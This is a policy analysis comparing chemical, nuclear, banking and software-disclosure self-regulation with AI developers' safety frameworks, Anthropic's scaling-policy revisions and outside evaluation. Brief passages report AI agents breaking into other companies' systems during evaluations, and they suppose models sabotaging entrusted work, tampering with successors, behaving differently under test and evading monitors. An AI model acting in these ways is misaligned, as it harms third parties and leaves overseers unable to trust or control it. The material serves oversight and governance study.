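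The association later tightened its rules. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme replied to its critics that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. Certification covers a company's management system, which the company can run properly without setting itself demanding targets.

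The practice is still spreading. Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026) reports that Canada's association, which started Responsible Care, has made the American certification model the only one available to its members. The American Chemistry Council, the successor to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, says its members have achieved record safety performance.

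### INPO and the nuclear operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its founding chairman later said that an accident at any plant would affect every other, which made each operator a hostage of the others. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which takes its title from that remark, gave the first detailed account of how the institute worked.

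INPO sends teams of inspectors, including experienced staff from other operators, to each plant. They observe the work, question employees and rate the plant, and INPO keeps the rating private. Chief executives must attend a meeting where INPO discusses the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session where the executives see the operators ranked from best to worst. A chief executive whose company ranks near the bottom has to face colleagues who know that an accident at one of its plants could close theirs.

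Operators also have a financial reason to care about each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The operators' mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who prefers INPO to the government regulator, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

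The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to close. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox think it may explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. They also note that INPO involved fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them.

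The commission had trouble judging plant management. According to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), it paid for research on how to do it after Three Mile Island, but demands for numbers and correlations blocked a formal standard, and the industry resisted intrusive inspections of management. In the mid-1980s the commission deferred to INPO. Private ratings probably make plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but they prevent the public from checking whether INPO is strict enough.

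American reactors ran about 60% of the time in INPO's early years and more than 90% by 2010, Claims Journal reports. A plant that rarely breaks down is usually well run, so this is some evidence of better safety. INPO's contribution is hard to separate from other changes. The commission introduced many new rules after 1979, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulating electricity markets and bringing plants under fewer owners had improved reactors' operating performance by about 10%. Because every American operator belonged to INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members in the US, as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

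Two decades of peer inspection also did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking coolant had eaten through almost six inches of the reactor vessel's head, leaving a quarter-inch layer (Lochbaum, 2017). Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reported that a presidential commission recommended a peer-led safety organisation for oil and gas after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission wanted it to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the companies' main lobbying group, but in 2011 the companies created the Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

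### J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics and the Basel rules

In the early 1990s, large banks were trading so many kinds of bonds, currencies and derivatives that senior managers struggled to see how much their bank could lose overall. J.P. Morgan's staff developed a way to express the potential loss as a single figure, called value at risk. In October 1994, the bank published its method, RiskMetrics, and the market data needed to use it, both free of charge.

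Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. RiskMetrics usually set "rarely" at one trading day in 20. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, a loss of more than 1.65 standard deviations should occur about that often. For a $100 million portfolio whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, value at risk is therefore $1.65 million. To keep the figure current, RiskMetrics gave recent days more weight:

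new variance = 0.94 × previous variance + 0.06 × (latest daily return)²

Other banks and software sellers now had a template. J.P. Morgan had also helped create demand for it. In 1993 its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, led a study for the Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers and officials. The study recommended that derivatives dealers measure value at risk. The bank spun off the RiskMetrics business in 1998, and the financial data company MSCI bought it in 2010 for about $1.5 billion.

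The Basel Committee, where national supervisors agree on capital rules for banks, proposed a standard formula for trading risk in 1993. Banks objected that the formula was cruder than the models they already used. In 1996 the committee agreed that a bank could use its own model to calculate its capital requirement if its supervisor approved. This change was not due to J.P. Morgan alone, because several large banks had built such models before it published RiskMetrics. But by publishing RiskMetrics for free, J.P. Morgan made value at risk familiar to smaller banks and to supervisors.

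The committee limited its reliance on the banks' own estimates. Each bank had to estimate the ten-day loss it would exceed only 1% of the time, and hold at least three times that amount in capital. Supervisors also counted the days on which a bank lost more than its model's one-day estimate. An accurate model should produce two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. A bank with five or more faced a higher multiplier, up to a maximum of four for ten or more. A supervisor could also withdraw approval of the model.

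The method's main weakness is that its formula lowers the risk estimate after a calm period. Suppose that the daily moves in the $100 million portfolio fall from 1% to 0.5% and stay there for 50 trading days. The estimated standard deviation drops to about 0.53%, and value at risk drops to about $880,000. A trader with a fixed risk limit can now hold almost twice as much, even though the calm may be about to end. Value at risk also doesn't measure how large the rare losses that exceed it will be. Jon Danielsson and colleagues also argued in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001) that if many banks use similar models, a fall in prices leads them all to sell at once, which pushes prices down further.

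In 2007 and 2008, losses at several large banks exceeded the figures from their value-at-risk models far more often than the models allowed for, and the banks turned out to hold too little capital against their trading books. In response, the Basel Committee made banks add a second calculation in 2009, based on a period of severe stress. It also asked banks to run identical hypothetical portfolios through their approved models, and reported in 2013 that the results varied widely. In 2016 it decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the worst 2.5% of cases.

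Early in 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase, J.P. Morgan's successor, switched to a new value-at-risk model, which roughly halved the measured risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The bank went on to lose more than $6 billion on that portfolio.

### Google's 90-day deadline

In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's competitors. When the team finds a flaw, it tells the software's maker privately and allows 90 days for a fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes the technical details, which attackers can also read.

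Before Google set its deadline, the CERT Coordination Center, a security organisation at Carnegie Mellon University, had since 2000 been giving software makers 45 days to fix a flaw before making it public. Google's approach was new because a well-funded team at a leading company kept finding serious flaws in rivals' products and rarely made exceptions to the deadline. The policy was aggressive, and Google had to apply it to its own products to avoid appearing hypocritical.

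Microsoft objected within months. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha" and that customers might suffer for it. Google argued that attackers may already know about a flaw, and that software makers with no deadline had often taken many months to fix one. The next month Google kept the 90-day deadline but offered up to 14 extra days to makers with a fix on the way, and stopped deadlines from falling on weekends and holidays.

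Microsoft's complaint exposed a weakness in the original rule, since a fix protects people only after they install it. In 2021 the team adopted a timetable called 90+30. If a maker fixes a flaw within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team normally publishes them straight away. Makers get seven days instead of 90 to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In July 2025 the team kept this timetable and began a trial of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without giving technical details.

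Other companies' security researchers, including those at Facebook, Cisco and GitHub, have adopted 90-day deadlines. No law requires 90 days, and the number has no particular scientific basis.

Project Zero's own figures suggest that makers now respond faster. It reported 376 flaws under the standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, and makers fixed 93% of them. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Makers may have been getting faster for other reasons, but independent research also links disclosure to faster fixes. In 2010, before Project Zero existed, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw became public. Neither result establishes that users suffered fewer attacks. Fixing flaws quickly is also harder for some makers than others. In 2025 volunteers who maintain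 FFmpeg, a free video tool, complained that Google was using AI to find flaws in their code and leaving unpaid people to fix them under a deadline.

### How much carries over to AI

| Practice | Who could detect non-compliance | Who could punish it | Did outcomes improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | At first, only the company itself; outside certifiers from 2005 | The trade association, which for years expelled nobody | Pollution fell no faster than at non-members; accidents probably fell; certification had no measurable effect |
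| INPO | Inspectors, including staff from other plants | Fellow chief executives, insurers and the regulator | Reactors ran much more reliably, but INPO's share of the credit is unclear |
| Banks' internal risk models | Supervisors, by comparing forecasts with losses | Supervisors, by raising capital requirements | Banks measured everyday risks better but badly underestimated a crisis |
| 90-day deadline | Project Zero, by checking for a fix | Project Zero, by publishing the flaw | Makers fixed flaws faster; the effect on attacks is unknown |

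AI safety frameworks most resemble Responsible Care, since a developer largely sets its own thresholds and reports its own progress. But King and Lenox could show the programme's weakness only because the law required every large factory to report its emissions. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. That is true of AI, because developers publish no common measure of harm, so a framework could have no effect for years without anyone noticing.

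The certification studies should also lower expectations of the external auditors the White House accord calls for. If AI companies behave like chemical companies, they will work harder to prevent failures that cost them money, such as a model deleting a customer's data, than to prevent harm to third parties.

INPO looks promising for AI at first, because the leading developers are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. But most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate local markets and gained nothing from a neighbour's bad inspection. AI developers sell to the same customers, so one company's failure may be another's opportunity. No law makes them pay for each other's accidents, and the accord gives no agency the power to shut anyone down. INPO's inspectors could also draw on years of experience with reactors that changed slowly, while developers replace their models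 within months. The private ranking would be the easiest part to borrow, provided that antitrust lawyers were satisfied, but without an insurer or regulator behind it, a low-ranked company could shrug it off. (Some advocates of an AI oversight body prefer to start from FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.)

RiskMetrics suggests that a free, usable method can spread quickly, and an AI developer or evaluator that gave away a good set of tests might have similar success. Regulators would then be tempted to adopt those tests because everyone already had them. But the banks' experience is a reason to be cautious about relying on the results, because a bank could compare its model's forecast with its actual profit or loss 250 times a year and the model could still fail in a crisis. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic misuse of AI, and if all developers ran the same tests, they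 would probably miss the same dangers.

Project Zero's approach works best for flaws that an outsider can demonstrate without the company's help, including many ways of bypassing the safeguards on a publicly available model. It works less well when there is no quick fix. A software maker can often repair a few lines of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model, and publishing the flaw after 90 days could leave every user exposed. The approach hardly works at all for dangers that appear only inside the company, such as an unreleased model misbehaving during training. Google could publish Windows flaws over Microsoft's objections because it needed nothing from Microsoft. An evaluator such as SecureBio, which needs Anthropic's approval to publish, would probably not be invited back if it published over Anthropic's objections.

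## How did safety frameworks spread, and why did the strictest pledge not last?

AI companies made their first joint safety promises in July 2023, when seven developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The signatories promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also accepted a general duty to make products safe before release, but the commitments did not specify when to stop or what to do if a test went badly.

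Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy filled that gap in September 2023. Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in tiers called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards. ASL-3 required filters that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security strong enough to stop criminals, though not foreign governments, from stealing the model's weights.

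Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explained what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. Anthropic would first look for an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If that failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

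### From one framework to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) credits that policy with encouraging both. The three documents do share some unusual details, such as a plan to retest models whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown by a set factor. Anthropic set the factor at four, OpenAI at two and Google DeepMind at six.

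The idea also came from outside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he helped METR develop and pitch the concept in 2023. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may therefore have been responding to METR and the government as much as to a competitor.

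Days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, which made Anthropic's pledge an industry commitment, at least on paper.

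Four more companies signed later. By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. They included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, along with IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung. Some of the eight had little work left for a framework to cover. Inflection, for instance, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. But Zhipu and MiniMax have continued to release capable models. Two other leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments.

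### Which parts the companies copied

Six of the twelve published frameworks contain all nine elements that METR looked for: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's contains four. All or nearly all twelve cover deployment safeguards, accountability, updates and the protection of model weights. But Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, and Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA give no timetable for testing.

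The thresholds can look similar, but they don't all measure a model's help against the same baseline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and G42 all set a biology threshold at a model that gives serious help to someone with limited training. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's model already offered the same help, a new model might therefore stay below Meta's threshold but cross OpenAI's.

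Companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. In METR's comparison, eleven companies cover biological or chemical weapons and at least ten cover cyberattacks, but only six cover models that automate AI research. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but removed it in April 2025, a few months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

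The largest gap concerns when companies would stop. Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI published no conditions for halting development, and Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA published none for halting deployment. All six had promised in Seoul to do both if necessary. Protecting model weights is easier to agree to, since a developer's weights are also its most valuable trade secret. Chemical companies similarly prevented more of the accidents that destroyed their own plants than of the pollution that harmed their neighbours.

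### Two attempts to keep score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded the supporting passages and their reasoning for each company's score on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

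They also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore close much of the gap by copying each other.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
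| Identification: finding the dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring them and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Companies can copy the most from each other in governance, probably because, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, they can borrow governance practices from older industries. Even so, seven companies scored zero on internal audit. There is less to copy in risk analysis, where every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe".

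These scores measure what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues took their benchmark from an earlier proposal by a group that included one of their co-authors, Siméon Campos, so a low score may partly reflect a company's disagreement with them about what a framework should contain. The scores also predate version 3.0, so Anthropic ranked first for a policy it has since replaced.

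Wang and colleagues tried to get closer to measuring what companies do. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered the questions for all 16 signatories, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score across the companies was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

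Those eleven zeros are hard to interpret. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that kept the details secret to protect against attackers would score zero, while one that described mediocre controls in a blog post might score full marks. Some signatories develop few models and so have few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems but argue that a company that makes a public promise should show how it is keeping it. They also can't tell whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have done the same work without signing.

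Neither study could show what staff did when a model neared a threshold. Anthropic has published a rare account of this, though it is self-reported. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists four places where it fell short of the letter of its first policy. It finished one round of tests three days late. It changed some of the tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy. In some tests, staff did not use basic ways to get the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. One set of tests wasn't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

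Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The weak testing methods are the most worrying, because they can make a model look less capable than it is and so keep it below a threshold. Readers could not have discovered them from the published framework alone. After the review, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

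### Matching clauses

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could lower its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. A term like this is a matching clause, because it ties one company's safeguards to another's.

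Other companies had given themselves room to loosen their safeguards in response to competitors before OpenAI did. Anthropic's original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened that exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By version 2.2, the clause was in a footnote to a paragraph about how Anthropic approved changes to the policy. Google DeepMind had also written in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on what others did. According to Karnofsky, METR had recommended some flexibility of this kind when it first described such policies in 2023. The template that spread through the industry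 therefore allowed companies to loosen their safeguards in some circumstances from the start.

OpenAI promised to stay safer than whichever competitor had triggered its clause. Anthropic's clause did not include that promise, but it committed the company to admit how dangerous the overall situation was and to lobby the US government for regulation.

Anthropic's clause relied on the idea that it would add little to the danger once another company had gone ahead. That may be true of each company, but the small increases can add up if several companies act on it. Suppose a careless developer creates a risk of 10 units, and four others could each add 1 unit by relaxing their safeguards. The first to relax raises the total by a tenth and the last by a thirteenth, so each can describe its own effect as small, but together they raise the risk by 40%. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that measuring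 risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to every frontier developer. In shortened form:

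| When models can... | Anthropic alone plans to... | It recommends that every developer... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| help expert teams make far more destructive weapons of this kind | extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threats | make the same argument for well-funded attackers |
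| sabotage important work that people have entrusted to them | report on their abilities, how it monitors them and the risk | make a strong argument that they will not |
| replace or dramatically speed up large research teams | pursue ambitious security research, log critical development work and publish externally reviewed reports | make a strong argument covering governments, malicious staff and the models themselves |

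Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows but doesn't guarantee it. In the other two rows, the gap includes security strong enough to keep out government hackers. The older policy required that level of security for its most advanced thresholds. Anthropic now only recommends it to the industry, and states that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally.

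Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable". In version 3.0 that meant a model able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it may not delay to do so.

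Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the case people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The old policy started from strict safeguards and allowed the company to relax them if rivals were lax. As Williams and Freund observe, the new one starts from a lower level of safeguards and requires more only if rivals do more or Anthropic is well ahead.

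Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals on which the company will grade itself. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also covers models used only internally if they pose significant extra risk. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults about the policy. The old pledge was meant to prevent Anthropic from continuing when it considered the danger high, but under the new policy it could do so and explain its decision in a Risk Report.

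Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of dangers, along with references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these changes in the policy. Dropping cyber operations looks odd in a year when AI agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other companies' systems.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

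Anthropic's first reason was that its test results were often inconclusive. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results were unlikely to do that.

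The other reasons were that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and that the next tier of safeguards looked too demanding for one company. Anthropic cites a RAND study on protecting model weights, which found that the highest level of security was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky adds that the old policy had begun to create the wrong incentives. Its thresholds had worked well for ASL-3, where the goal was difficult but achievable. Staff in many departments had to cooperate to make the filters work, and he doubts they would have done so without a written requirement. The next tier seemed so far out of reach that staff lost their sense of urgency. He saw no plausible way to meet it within about two years without pausing or doing something almost as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed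 a threshold would have had such serious consequences that the people assessing the risk were under pressure not to do it. This is a strong objection to strict pledges in general, since a company that writes its own test can avoid the consequences by deciding that its model hasn't crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky denies that the aim was ever a voluntary pause, and he takes significant responsibility for the change. He also accepts that Anthropic is to blame for the impression that it had bound itself.

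### The case against, and the reply

The policy's critics saw a company that had kept its promise while it was cheap. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled being told by Anthropic employees that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, reacted that he had been right to call the policy empty. (A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong wanted to know where he had said so beforehand.)

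The timing partly supports the critics. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below it. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements to exclude sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 later that month. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold.

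Some of Anthropic's reasons for the earlier changes were plausible. For instance, it argued that the danger at ASL-3 came mostly from large numbers of people misusing the model, which an insider stealing the weights would hardly affect. Crossing the junior-researcher threshold would not have forced a pause either, because it required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the risks were acceptable. The demanding requirements came one level up. So the pledge had not quite begun to constrain Anthropic when the company dropped it, but the company could see that it soon would.

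Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone would not make the world safer. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In February 2026 it conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

The strength of that defence depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist looking for help with a weapon will use whichever suitable model has the weakest safeguards, so one careful company's pause may change very little. A pause may do more if each company's model might escape control independently. Suppose three developers each run a 2% risk of catastrophe, or about 6% in total. If one pauses, the total falls to about 4%. The pause would achieve nothing if the risk from each of the other two rose to 3%, perhaps because they lost the benefit of the first company's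 research or gained its customers and sped up. Anthropic may be right that this would happen, but it has a commercial interest in thinking so.

Anthropic also argues that rivals copied its framework, which raises the question of why they wouldn't copy a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have led others to act. Karnofsky expects that most people would have dismissed it as a false alarm because the evidence was so unclear. He doesn't rule out that a lone pause could someday be the best way to warn the world, but he doesn't think a company should commit to one in advance. Companies more readily copy practices that require little sacrifice, so Anthropic can consistently hold that rivals would copy its framework but not a pause. The same tendency limits what the race to the top can achieve.

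Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0 but changed their minds. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an openly weaker policy to a strict one that Anthropic would use a footnote to avoid. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

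### Later revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic had not given up pausing altogether, as some readers believed it had, but considering a pause is a much weaker commitment than the old pledge.

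Other changes affected who can check the company. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer. In July, Anthropic stopped giving fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees. It also committed to disclosing when it has redacted the public version.

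The threshold for automated research has proved especially difficult to define, and Anthropic rewrote it in April and July. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration looks likely. The threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays level.

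METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which sounds close to this. The finding doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research, not with the previous year. Under its policy, Anthropic makes the judgement itself.

### Applying the four tests

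Safety frameworks have spread to nearly all the leading American developers but not to the Chinese signatories. The frameworks are more alike in structure than in what they require. On the first two tests, then, publishing a framework counts as a de facto standard among Western frontier developers, but promising to stop does not.

Little happened to the eight companies that missed the Seoul deadline by at least ten months, beyond how they were listed, or not listed, in tables compiled by others. Anthropic was hurt more by weakening its framework than most of them were by never publishing one, because some of its supporters felt misled. That gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. California has since made publication a legal duty for large developers, which makes it harder to tell how much of the practice would continue if companies were only expected to publish.

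Companies kept only parts of their safety frameworks when the frameworks conflicted with commercial interests. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which had proved affordable, and continued to publish a framework. It dropped the promise that might have forced it to stop competing, and OpenAI had already made its safeguards conditional on what competitors did. Both companies could make these changes without breaking their frameworks because they could rewrite them.

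## Is outside evaluation becoming an industry standard?

A developer that writes its own safety framework usually also decides whether it has complied. Outside evaluators can give a second opinion, and developers have invited some of them to test models since 2023. For most of that time, evaluators got access to a model shortly before its release and saw little of how the company worked. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, with access much like an employee's. Over the next two months, the two companies settled on quite different versions of that promise.

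### Testing by invitation

In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. According to the blog AI Lab Watch, METR seemed to have had no special access to later models, and other evaluators had little. Many people in AI safety nevertheless assumed that METR had continued this testing. Developers don't have to announce that they have stopped inviting an evaluator, so the practice can lapse without outsiders noticing.

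Governments supplied the next group of testers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release, though the institute had no power to require this. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as among the first to make voluntary agreements with both the American and British institutes. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the two government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model, and said they had received early versions as well as release candidates. OpenAI also arranged outside tests of GPT-5, including tests of hacking, laboratory planning and evading oversight.

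In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to peer review, with each running its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both published their results that August. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* reports that OpenAI found Anthropic's Claude models good at giving priority to the right instructions, but its own o3 and o4-mini better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Claude often declined to answer when it might be wrong, while OpenAI's models answered more questions but more of their answers were made up.

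According to VentureBeat, Anthropic compared notes because no one team could explore all the ways to design such tests. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, linked the exchange to the larger question of how the industry "sets a standard for safety and collaboration" while its members compete for staff and customers. The exchange was a fairly safe way to start, since both companies were testing products that were already publicly available, and OpenAI stressed that the results were not a ranking. Unlike the nuclear operators' inspectors, neither team examined how the other company was run.

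Anthropic took a bigger risk when it asked METR to review the reports in which it argues that its models are safe enough. METR began with a pilot report in 2025. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

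A developer that only wanted praise would have looked for a different reviewer after that. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and until recently outside evaluators often received only the last one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the most serious incident of the year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. The problem arose during development, long before outside evaluators normally see a model.

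Apollo gives three reasons to start evaluating before release and to examine more than the model itself. First, a model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. Second, the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running, and testing the model will not reveal gaps in them. Third, models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

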